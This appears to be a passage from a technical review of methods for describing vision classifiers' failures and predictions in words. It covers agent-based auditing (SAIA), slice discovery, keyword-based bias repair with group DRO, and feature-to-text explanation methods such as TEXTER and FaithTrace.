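The best-of-ten comparison is the strongest argument that SAIA's later rounds are useful. Li and colleagues ran the MAIA-style agent ten times and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score, so that agent also benefited from selection on the headline measure. SAIA still scored higher, so repeated attempts alone can't explain its lead. It is unclear whether reflection is responsible, because each new round also gives SAIA 20 more scored pictures, chosen to challenge its current answer. The ten independent runs start from the same top-scoring photographs and may all make the same mistake. Giving the MAIA-style agent the extra pictures without telling it to reconsider would separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of reflection.

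### When two attributes matter

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted attributes each. Five models require both attributes, and five accept either one. For example, one bench detector requires both a wooden bench and a beach. The table shows how the two kinds of bench detector score four pictures.

| Picture | Requires both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | High | High |
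| Wooden bench elsewhere | Low | High |
| Metal bench on a beach | Low | High |
| Metal bench elsewhere | Low | Low |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that require both, and one attribute in the other. The MAIA-style agent found one attribute in four of them and none in the other. Five models are too few for percentages like 80% and 0% to be precise. But if the four runs that found both attributes were distributed at random among the ten runs, all four would be SAIA's only about 2% of the time.

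The table suggests why the test helps here. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", most of the pictures generated to score high will show wooden benches away from a beach. Those pictures will score low, so the conclusion will fail and SAIA will have to keep looking.

The same conclusion also passes for a model that accepts either attribute, because wooden benches score high wherever they are, and metal benches score low unless one happens to be on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in only one of these five models, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain the one model where it found a single attribute, but in the other three it found neither. For the bench detector, SAIA reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which confuses both attributes with things that often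 accompany them.

Generating all four kinds of picture would identify either rule. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) takes this approach without an agent. It uses image generators with separate controls for factors such as lighting, viewpoint and material, and plans the combinations using the statistical theory of experimental design. It can test only the factors that have controls, whereas an agent can think of "beach" after looking at some photographs.

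### Dependencies that nobody would guess

SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower for the 30 models whose dependencies run against common associations, although these scores also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that Claude's prior associations narrow the range of hypotheses. This matters because unusual dependencies, such as the bias towards the left lane that GIFT recovered, are the ones an auditor is least likely to find without help.

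The image generator may be part of the problem, because it almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". Li and colleagues tested this with a tie detector that gives men higher scores. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of "a man" from none to all. SAIA found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, probably because nearly every score was then high and there was little to compare.

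In another experiment, half of the prompts were blanked so that the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, and then ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for example by editing a real photograph. These errors are easier to notice than a picture of a man in response to "a person wearing a tie", which doesn't look like an error.

An agent could also do well on the more ordinary models by guessing. A person or a language model told only that a surfboard detector has a bias might guess "beach". The benchmark partly guards against this by including five bus detectors, one for each colour, so the same guess can be right for only one of them. A useful control would be to have Claude guess from the name of the object alone.

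*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that such guessing is a real concern. The group built an agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, that explains parts of language models. Its explanations matched published ones fairly well, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could infer others from superficial cues. The group includes three of the researchers behind MAIA.

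### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians on crosswalks

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used networks, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and responds more strongly to cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues checked these conclusions on generated pictures and on real photographs selected with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores.

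| Network and object | Attribute | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues see as strong support. For CLIP, though, the differences shrink on real photographs. The gap for teachers falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the gap for wine glasses, a fifth case, falls from 0.06 to 0.01. CLIP's similarity scores usually vary within a narrow range, so a gap of 0.02 could still matter, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether it exceeds the ordinary variation between photographs.

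The gap for pedestrians is too large to dismiss, but the real photographs show only a correlation. People on a crosswalk are often close to the camera and in full view, while people elsewhere may be small or half hidden behind parked cars, so even a detector that ignored crosswalks would detect them less reliably. Replacing the crosswalk with plain road in the same photographs would be a better test, and SAIA already has an editing tool that could attempt it.

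Even if all four dependencies are real, they aren't equally worrying. A classroom is often the only visible sign that someone is a teacher, so CLIP can use little else to identify one. Relying on crosswalks to detect pedestrians is more worrying, because a car also needs to detect people who cross the road elsewhere. Li and colleagues leave such judgements to the user.

### When is an agent worth the trouble?

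An agent that chooses its own experiments is slower and harder to check than a fixed procedure, and its results aren't always better. Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a standard set of experimental results all at once, and its explanations were about as good as those of the agent that designed its own experiments. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge descriptions of neurons from two vision networks, and measured how well each description tracked a neuron's activation across all pictures instead of only those that activated it most. The best method overall, which beat the agent MAIA, uses no agent and describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

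*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loop but removes most of the agent's freedom. A small language model proposes a concept, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The neuron's average activation on those pictures goes on a scoreboard, which the language model uses to make its next proposal. After ten rounds, LINE clearly outperformed three methods without a loop on a benchmark that also uses generated pictures. As with SAIA, the search and the benchmark use similar criteria. On a different measure, which compares a neuron's activations with how well its label fits each picture, one of the other methods did better than LINE on both networks trained to recognise places.

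The best evidence for agents on vision models comes from a different task, repairing damaged models. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers and other vision models faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or flipped filters. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run a limited number of pictures through the model. In most rounds it wasn't told whether anything was wrong. It had to name the fault, if there was one, and repair it by editing the weights.

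These are technical faults, not learned dependencies like snow, but the study includes two controls that SAIA's benchmark lacks. The first is a set of 21 undamaged models, and the agent changed none of them. The second is a fixed script that the researchers wrote for the known types of fault. It repaired 30 of 48 damaged models and the agent repaired 33, so the agent added little. On five types of fault that the script was not written for, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four.

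If that carries over to classifiers' dependencies, an auditor who already suspects snow needs only a fixed test, and an agent is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Even then, an agent finding nothing would be only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. On Vision Transformers, one type of network, Claude declared models undamaged when the fault had lowered their accuracy by one to three points.

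## What can be learned in words from the photographs a classifier gets wrong?

Anyone with a set of labelled photographs can start from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it mislabels 40 photographs of dog sleds, and 30 of them show a sled on bare ground. The phrase "sleds without snow" then describes most of these mistakes, and suggests that the classifier responds to snow.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. Slice discovery is the search for meaningful slices on which a model does badly, when nobody has labelled the attribute. In one example, classifiers detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays partly by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often miss the condition in patients without a drain, many of whom presumably haven't been treated yet.

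### How a high average hides a failing group

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of faces, 20 of which show blond men. A hair-colour classifier gets 960 of the other 980 right, but only 8 of the 20 blond men. Its overall accuracy is 96.8%, although its accuracy on blond men is 40%. Even if it got every blond man wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 96%.

Two datasets serve as the standard tests. In CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, the task is to separate blond from non-blond people, and few of the blond people are men. Waterbirds combines cut-out birds with backgrounds from other photographs, so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Each dataset has two classes and one other two-valued attribute, which makes four groups, such as landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.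 *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary training typically gives 94.9% accuracy on average but 47.7% for the worst group on CelebA, and 97.3% and 62.6% on Waterbirds.

Researchers know which groups of images classifiers get wrong in both datasets, so they can check whether a method finds the right words. But they also know what to look for, whereas an auditor of a new classifier does not.

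### Naming clusters of mistakes

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, places each photograph in CLIP's embedding space and looks for clusters of nearby photographs that share a true label and a predicted label. A setting controls how much the labels count relative to position. If they count too little, a cluster mixes mistakes with correct answers, and if they count too much, its photographs may have nothing visible in common.

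Domino names a cluster by averaging the positions of its photographs and subtracting the average position of the class. For a cluster of sleds on grass, this should leave something like "grass". Domino then returns the phrase closest to the remainder from thousands prepared in advance.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, which included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%. The researchers warn that such a tool could give a false sense of security, which is a risk because Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices.

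For slices like those in Waterbirds, where a class is correlated with something else, the much simpler method of sorting photographs by true and predicted label beat Domino's clustering. This makes sense, because if most waterbirds mistaken for landbirds stand on land, the list of those mistakes is already close to the slice and only needs a name.

The classifier influences Domino's names only through its predictions. When Eyuboglu and colleagues clustered photographs by the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's, the share of each cluster's top ten photographs that belonged to the true slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for correlated attributes, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute has to represent it. CLIP's clusters are easier to name, but they group photographs that CLIP represents similarly, and the classifier may have failed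 on photographs in the same cluster for different reasons.

### Keywords from captions

Kim and colleagues avoid a fixed list of phrases. Their method, Bias-to-Text, captions the misclassified photographs of one class and extracts up to 20 common keywords. It then gives each keyword a the score

s(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified photographs − average similarity of a to the correctly classified ones

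where CLIP measures the similarity. A word like "bird" fits both sets, so it scores close to zero or below. The table shows some keywords for ordinarily trained classifiers.

| Class and its accuracy | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| Waterbird, 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| Waterbird, 75.6% | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| Landbird, 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
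| Landbird, 89.9% | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |

The method finds the known groups. It produced "man", "forest" and "beach" with all five captioning models, so these words don't depend on which of the five is used.

The score is less reliable as a measure of how serious a failure is. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between score and accuracy, but in that comparison they used CLIP's similarity to the keyword both to compute the score and to define the subgroup. Both numbers therefore measure how well the same similarity separates mistakes from correct answers, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. The accuracies in the table seem to be for images whose captions contain the keyword, and they follow the score less closely. For example, "forest" scores higher than "branch", although the classifier does much worse on "branch".

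A keyword can also come from an error in the captions or the labels. For photographs of wardrobes in homes around the world, one keyword was "cave". It came from captions such as "the cave is full of surprises", written about a wardrobe in a dark room in Tanzania. The keyword points to a real failure on homes in poorer countries, but the captions were wrong about the cave. Among ImageNet photographs labelled "fly", the keyword "bee" turned up because some were mislabelled photographs of bees, which the classifier had identified correctly.

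### Testing a caption on new pictures

Bias-to-Text also found that CLIP, used as a classifier, tends to mistake ants for bees when there are flowers in the picture. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found that a ResNet-50 tends to make a similar mistake with flies. Their method tests its descriptions on new pictures.

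In one method, researchers generate pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and keep those that the classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these pictures, and the image generator draws new ones from the captions. If the classifier gets the new pictures wrong more often than the plain ones, the caption describes a slice, a kind of picture on which the classifier is less accurate. The researchers then shorten the caption by testing one sentence at a time.

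Adding "it is on a flower" raised the share of flies labelled "bee" from 0.0014% to 0.72%, roughly a 500-fold increase. Adding "it is in a net" raised the share of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%. The ratios are large mainly because the plain generated pictures were easy to classify. The ResNet-50 got less than 1% of them wrong, compared with 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in real ImageNet photographs.

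The checks on other pictures are therefore more informative. With a second image generator, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from 0 to 9 of 30 when the prompt mentioned a flower. On photographs from a web search, it rose from 0 to 2 of 30, and the number of crayfish labelled as fences rose from 0 to 4 of 30 when they were in nets. These samples are small, but DiffExplainer also linked flowers to "bee" in CaffeNet, so three methods have now found this link in three different classifiers.

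The method misses failures on images that the generator rarely produces. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, it found the sentence "the background is green". When the researchers tried images of cats walking in snow, the mistake was five times as frequent, at 0.016% against 0.0032%. Wiles and colleagues stress that the method can show that failures exist but not that they are absent.

### Hypotheses from a language model

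*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) looks for what correctly classified photographs contain that misclassified ones lack. Bias-to-Text describes misclassified waterbirds as in a forest, while LADDER describes correctly classified ones as near an ocean, a lake or a boat.

LADDER also uses the classifier's features, not just its list of mistakes. It learns a linear map from these features to CLIP's space, and subtracts the average position of the misclassified photographs from that of the correctly classified ones. It then retrieves the 200 captions closest to this difference. GPT-4o reads the captions, without seeing any pictures, and proposes hypotheses about which attributes the classifier depends on. For each hypothesis, it also writes five test sentences, such as descriptions of birds on water.

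To test a hypothesis, LADDER selects the photographs that fit these sentences poorly. It reports them as a slice if their error rate is at least 10% higher than that of the whole class. GPT-4o's instructions assume that the classifier has a bias, but a wrong guess about that bias can still fail the test.

On chest X-rays, LADDER rediscovered the problem with chest drains. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 31% in patients without one. LADDER can also work from records instead of captions. For a breast cancer classifier, it found a 19.5% gap in accuracy between patients over 70 and the rest. It also found a 10% gap between images whose files encode brightness in two different ways, a difference that a caption would probably not have mentioned.

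The test is still correlational and relies on CLIP to decide which photographs have the attribute. LADDER reports accuracy of 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for other waterbirds. Flying may help the classifier, but sentences about flying birds may also fit pictures with open sea and sky, in which case the gap again comes from the background.

### How words become a repair

Once a slice has a name, CLIP can sort the training photographs by it. Bias-to-Text compares each photograph with prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and assigns it to the group whose prompt matches best. Combining these assignments with the class labels gives the four groups without anyone labelling backgrounds by hand.

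The next step is to retrain the classifier with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs. Group DRO minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in g)

In the example with 20 blond men among 1,000 photographs, the men account for 2% of the weight in the average loss that ordinary training minimises. Group DRO minimises only the men's loss for as long as it is the highest of the four groups' losses.

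LADDER instead repairs the classifier by retraining only its final layer, once for each hypothesis, on a balanced set of held-out photographs. It then classifies each new photograph with the version whose hypothesis fits that photograph best.

Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to form groups and then retrained with group DRO. They report these accuracies, in per cent.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
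|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| LADDER | 89.2 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| DEXTER | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

All three sets of words work about as well as true group labels, though they take much less work to obtain. The repair lowers average accuracy somewhat. With DEXTER, the drop is about three points on CelebA and five on Waterbirds.

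The order of the three methods means little. Bias-to-Text's results on CelebA vary by about 0.9 points between runs, which is as large as the gap between it and DEXTER. LADDER uses a different repair, so comparing it with the other two tests the repair as well as the words. Ghosh and colleagues also start from stronger classifiers in their own paper, with worst-group accuracies of 62.2% on CelebA and 69.1% on Waterbirds after ordinary training. In that paper, replacing the captioner with GPT-4o raised LADDER's results by 1.4 and 1.7 points, nearly as much as the gaps between the methods.

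A good description of the bias also can't make up for missing photographs. Kim and colleagues tested Bias-to-Text on a dataset of cats and dogs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors. In the version with the strongest bias, it raised worst-group accuracy from 37.5% to 51.6%, and even using the true groups raised it to only 52.6%.

### How much of DEXTER's result is data-free?

Carnemolla and colleagues mark DEXTER as the only method in their comparison that uses no data, which is true of its search for words. They ran this search four times per class with a one-word prompt, excluding words already found. It returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds.

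None of the eight words names a bird. The prompts had the form "a picture of a lake", so the classifier was probably labeling pictures with no bird in them as "waterbird". DEXTER correctly identified the classifier's known reliance on backgrounds without using any photographs from the dataset.

The accuracies in the table require the dataset's photographs and class labels, which are used both to form the groups and to retrain the classifier. To form the groups, CLIP compares every training photograph with the average of the four words for each class. A photograph labelled "landbird" that is closer to the waterbird words goes into the group of landbirds on water. DEXTER needs no group labels, but neither do Bias-to-Text and LADDER. Someone with only the classifier's weights could get the words but could not measure or repair the failure.

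DEXTER's main advantage is that it doesn't need misclassified photographs. It can still return "lake" when an auditor's photographs include no landbirds on water, a case in which Bias-to-Text has nothing to caption.

### A true explanation or a useful group name?

It is tempting to conclude that the words must be right because the repair works. Several results suggest otherwise.

Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training doesn't require describing the groups in words. A method called CNC, which infers groups without naming them, reaches worst-group accuracies of 88.8% on CelebA and 88.5% on Waterbirds.

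Wrong words also do little harm to accuracy. When Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy changed from 90.4% to 90.0%, within the normal variation. They present this as a strength, since a useless keyword only produces a random group. But it also means that high accuracy doesn't show that every word in a list is correct. DEXTER's words for "blond" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Person" and "head" fit nearly every portrait, yet the list gave the best CelebA result in the table.

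A word can be a useful name for a group of errors and still be the wrong explanation for them. Suppose a hair-colour classifier fails on blond men because it has learned to look for long hair. Sorting the photographs by "man" would collect most of the short-haired blond people, and retraining would improve accuracy on them. But "the classifier responds to gender" would still be false, and short-haired women might have been misclassified for the same reason. GIFT's edits of CelebA faces showed how easily a correlated word can mislead, since the attribute most correlated with "old" had almost no effect when it was edited.

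Kim and colleagues chose their training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation photographs. If they used the true groups for this, part of the improvement came from labels that the method is supposed to do without. They also did not include a control that retrains under the same procedure with groups based on "face" alone, or on some other irrelevant word. Comparing that control with "man" would show how much the word itself contributes.

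Agreement between two methods is more direct evidence about the words. Bias-to-Text started from photographs and found the word "man" among the blond people the classifier missed. DEXTER instead searched for what raises the classifier's "blond" output, and found "woman". Both results point to the same dependence on gender, but their agreement isn't conclusive, because the diffusion model may tend to draw blond hair when asked for a woman.

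Kim and colleagues also added the keywords to CLIP's prompts when CLIP was the classifier, for example adding "in the forest" to "a photo of a landbird". On Waterbirds, keywords with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, while those with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. The choice of word clearly matters here, but the result only shows which words help CLIP, and another classifier may have failed for other reasons.

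*CB-SLICE* (2026) is an attempt to connect the names more closely to the classifier. It searches for slices inside concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first estimate a list of named concepts and then base the label on those estimates. If such a model mislabels a group of sleds because its estimate for "snow" is low, that estimate is part of the calculation, so there is no need to infer the reason from captions. The method applies only to classifiers built this way, and a concept's name can still poorly describe what the model uses to estimate it.

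*GH-ESD* (2025) argues that Waterbirds and similar benchmarks rely on artificial correlations and don't capture how complex real failures are. It covers systems that locate or outline objects, where a failure may concern one small object in a crowded picture. A language model proposes failure patterns, and a vision-language model checks them against specific regions. Its benchmark consists of slices that experts identified among the real mistakes of several object detectors and a segmentation model, rather than failures planted in advance.

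## How can a single prediction be explained in words without human-written explanations?

Slices and keywords describe groups of photographs, so they don't explain why a classifier labelled one particular photograph "dog sled". Generators trained on human rationales can write a sentence about that photograph, but the sentence mostly reflects what annotators would have said. Several methods since 2023 instead compare the photograph with candidate phrases. A small trained map puts the classifier's features for the photograph and a text encoder's vectors for the phrases in the same space, and the phrases that match the photograph best become the explanation.

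### From the classifier's features to CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, make use of the fact that CLIP already places pictures and texts in one space. Let z be the classifier's features for a picture x, and E(x) the vector that CLIP's image encoder gives for the same picture. Their map is affine, which means a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

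h(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b to minimise

average over training pictures of ‖Wz + b − E(x)‖²

This requires images, here ImageNet's training photographs, but no labels or captions. CLIP's text encoder then turns a phrase such as "in a tree" into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and h(z) measures the fit. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

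The map is deliberately simple because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the features when mapping them to CLIP, and the words would then describe the map more than the classifier.

An affine map from a classifier's features to CLIP's space works surprisingly well. American lobster was among the ImageNet classes that best fit "red food", and the photographs in that class that fit worst showed uncooked lobsters. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels could also sort pictures into broader categories, such as insects and carnivores, and some recognised colours better than CLIP. The reverse map worked less well, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer entries than most classifiers' features.

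Moayeri and colleagues also described whole classes by sending each class's weight vector through the map and having a program based on GPT-2 put the result into words. People agreed that the description matched the class in over 92% of cases, which shows that the map preserves the identity of a class. As a standard for explanations, this agreement has the same flaw as UNBOX's similarity scores, because a faithful description of the "dog sled" weights might mention only snow and so not match the class.

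### From text to the classifier's weights

Sammani and Deligiannis, whose method explained the turtle labelled "volcano", map text into the classifier's own space. Since the final layer multiplies features by weights, each class's weight vector lies in the same space as the features. Each weight vector also comes with a name, which gives 1,000 pairs of text and vector for an ImageNet classifier. A text encoder that has never processed pictures encodes "an image of a tench", and a small network turns the result into a vector ŵ. Training minimises

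sum over classes c of [1 − cos(ŵ_c, w_c)]

where w_c is the real weight vector. It takes about ten seconds and no pictures at all. Afterwards the network can map any phrase, and the cosine with the photograph's features measures the fit.

A thousand examples are very few for a map that has to handle any English phrase. To test the map, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 classes and had the extended classifier label photographs from the other 100, with all 1,000 classes as options. Accuracy was 33.3% for a ResNet-50, the highest among 38 classifiers, against 13.0% for the best earlier method. For 21 of the classifiers it was below 10%, and the lowest was 2.2%. Accuracy was higher, between 33% and 58%, when the 900 training classes were removed from the options. These tests used class names, the kind of text the map was trained on. The map presumably places a phrase like "a bright red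 glow" less reliably, because it is further from the training data.

To write a full sentence, GPT-2 proposes several next words at each step. The map places each possible continuation in the classifier's space, and GPT-2's output shifts towards the words that best fit the photograph's features. GPT-2 writes several complete sentences this way, which takes about 35 seconds in total. CLIP, which has no access to the classifier, then picks the sentence that best matches the photograph.

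CLIP is also used to compute one of the main evaluation scores. On this score, the new method's sentences for a ResNet-50 got 30.6, compared with about 28.5 for generators trained on human explanations, but sentences selected by CLIP should score well on a measure based on CLIP. A more relevant measure generates an image from the sentence and compares the classifier's features for that image with its features for the original photograph. On this measure, the new method scored 0.708 for the ResNet-50, and the trained generators scored 0.703 to 0.710. For DINOv2, a transformer, the new method scored 0.314, and the trained generators scored 0.354 to 0.362. So the new method did no better on the measure that involves the classifier, even though the trained generators' text was apparently the same for every classifier.

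Some individual sentences are still useful leads. For a jellyfish, the ResNet-50's explanation mentioned a glow, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that most jellyfish in the training photographs do glow. Other results are harder to believe. The phrase that best fit one transformer's features for a tench, a freshwater fish, was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the network splits the picture into patches and that several patches of fin look like legs. The map may also have simply put the phrase in the wrong place.

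### Why the closest phrase can be the wrong one

A classifier's features represent much of what is in a photograph, whether or not it matters for the label. The final layer may give a pattern in those features almost no weight, or a negative weight, for "dog sled". The similarity between a phrase and the features can't reveal this, because it doesn't take the weights into account.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives examples of explanations that fail to explain the prediction. When a classifier recognised a cat, Text-To-Concept's explanation was "cushions". When a classifier recognised a person in another photograph, the top phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". These phrases describe the scene well, but they would be the same if the question were why the classifier recognised the car.

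"Cushions" could still be correct, since a classifier trained on photographs of indoor cats might well use them. To find out, a method has to measure how the features affect the logit.

### Starting from the units behind the decision

One way to explain a single prediction is to describe only the units that contributed most to it. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) presents an early version of this approach for a ResNet-18. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units. MILAN then writes a short caption for each of the ten units with the largest shares. A three-by-three grid records where in the picture each unit was active, and GPT-4 turns the captions and locations into a paragraph. For a photograph labelled "lakeside",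 the paragraph mentioned water in the lower half and mountains in the upper half.

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the explanations by altering the image or the classifier. In the first test, people read an explanation and covered the parts of the image it mentioned, up to half of the area. This changed the label in 88% of cases, compared with 60% for explanations from NLX-GPT. In the second test, other people read an explanation and looked through a list of the classifier's units, each described by MILAN, to choose up to five that seemed to match. Switching those units off changed the label in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% for explanations from NLX-GPT and an image captioner.

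This is good evidence that the text points to units that matter, but the second test can't detect a wrong name. Suppose MILAN describes a snow unit as "sleds". The paragraph will mention sleds, the reader will pick the unit listed as "sleds", and switching it off will still change the label. GPT-4 also added some errors. Annotators found unsupported information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%, although it had been asked to summarize. The ResNet-18 was also only 41.4% accurate, so its labels may have been unusually easy to change.

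TEXTER, the method of Yamauchi and colleagues, avoids naming units one by one. It first scores each unit j by integrated gradients:

(z_j − z′_j) × average of ∂g/∂z_j on the path from z′ to z

where g is the logit of the class and z′ is a reference point, here all zeros. If only the linear final layer comes after these units, the gradient never changes and the score is simply the unit's activation times its weight, the same product that Singla and Feizi used to rank features. TEXTER keeps the top six units and uses activation maximisation to generate a picture that excites all six. This "concept image" goes through the classifier and the affine map to CLIP in place of the photograph, and the phrases closest to it become the explanation. For the cat, that was "whisker spots".

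Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the concept images keep what the decision depended on. A ResNet-50 gave 92% of them the label it had given the original photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. They then added a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features as a much longer list of mostly zeros, and chose the six units from that list. The share of matching labels rose to 99% for the transformer but fell to 83% for the ResNet-50.

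So the six units usually carry enough information to produce the label. It is less clear that the map translates them correctly, because it was trained on photographs, which look quite different from concept images. The photograph also affects the concept image only through the choice of six units, so two photographs with the same top six would lead to the same concept image, even if one showed a sled in a blizzard and the other a sled in a barn.

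TEXTER can explain any class, including one the classifier rejected. When a network labelled a water snake "stick insect", TEXTER's phrases for that class included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook twigs in the background for parts of an insect. The phrases for the correct class included "slithering through vegetation".

The quantitative evidence is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues mostly scored explanations by how well they matched TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER scored highest on this measure. Text-To-Concept scored highest when they used the original photographs instead. They also ran a test whose design favours neither method, in which a segmentation program finds the region that a phrase refers to and the researchers add or delete that region. Adding regions gave a ResNet-50 scores of 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.481 with Text-To-Concept's, and 0.482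 with phrases drawn at random from the same list (higher is better). TEXTER did better than random phrases on all five networks in this test, but by only 0.008 on the ResNet-50.

### What would raise the logit?

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) drops the concept image and uses the logit in the ranking. Its method, FaithTrace, changes the photograph's features slightly to fit a phrase better and calculates whether the logit rises.

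The first step is to find which change improves the fit. Write u = Wz + b for the photograph's position in CLIP's space, û for u scaled to length one, and t for the phrase's vector, also of length one. The similarity is

s = (t · u) / ‖u‖

Differentiating this quotient with respect to u gives

∂s/∂u = (t − s û) / ‖u‖

Subtracting s û removes the part of t that already points in the photograph's direction, so what remains is perpendicular to u. Since u depends on z through W, the chain rule gives the direction in the classifier's own feature space:

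v = ∂s/∂z = Wᵀ (t − s û) / ‖u‖

Only the direction matters here, so FaithTrace scales v to length one and calls it v̂. For a small step ε, the logit g changes by

g(z + ε v̂) − g(z) ≈ ε ∇g(z) · v̂

The influence of the phrase is the factor ∇g(z) · v̂, the directional derivative of the logit along v̂.

To see how this differs from similarity, suppose there are only two features, one for dogs and one for snow, and the map changes nothing (W is the identity and b is zero). The photograph has features (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the gradient of the "dog sled" logit is (2, 1).

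| Phrase | Similarity | Direction v̂ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs", at (1, 0) | 3/5 = 0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = +1 |
| "snow", at (0, 1) | 4/5 = 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = −1 |

Text-To-Concept would choose "snow", the better match, while FaithTrace counts it against the class and chooses "dogs".

The influence score describes what a small change to the features would do, so a negative score doesn't mean that the pattern lowered the logit in this photograph, and a positive score doesn't mean that the pattern is present. In the example, if the logit is 2 × dogs + 1 × snow, it is 10 for this photograph, and snow contributes 4 of those points. Removing all the snow would lower the logit to 6. The influence of "snow" is negative only because cosine similarity depends on proportions. To make the features more snow-like, the step adds snow and takes away dogs,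 which have the larger weight.

### FaithTrace's results

Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet test photographs from 200 classes. For each prediction, every method chose from the same list of 130 phrases. The table gives the influence of the top phrase for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Mean influence | Share of phrases with negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
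| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

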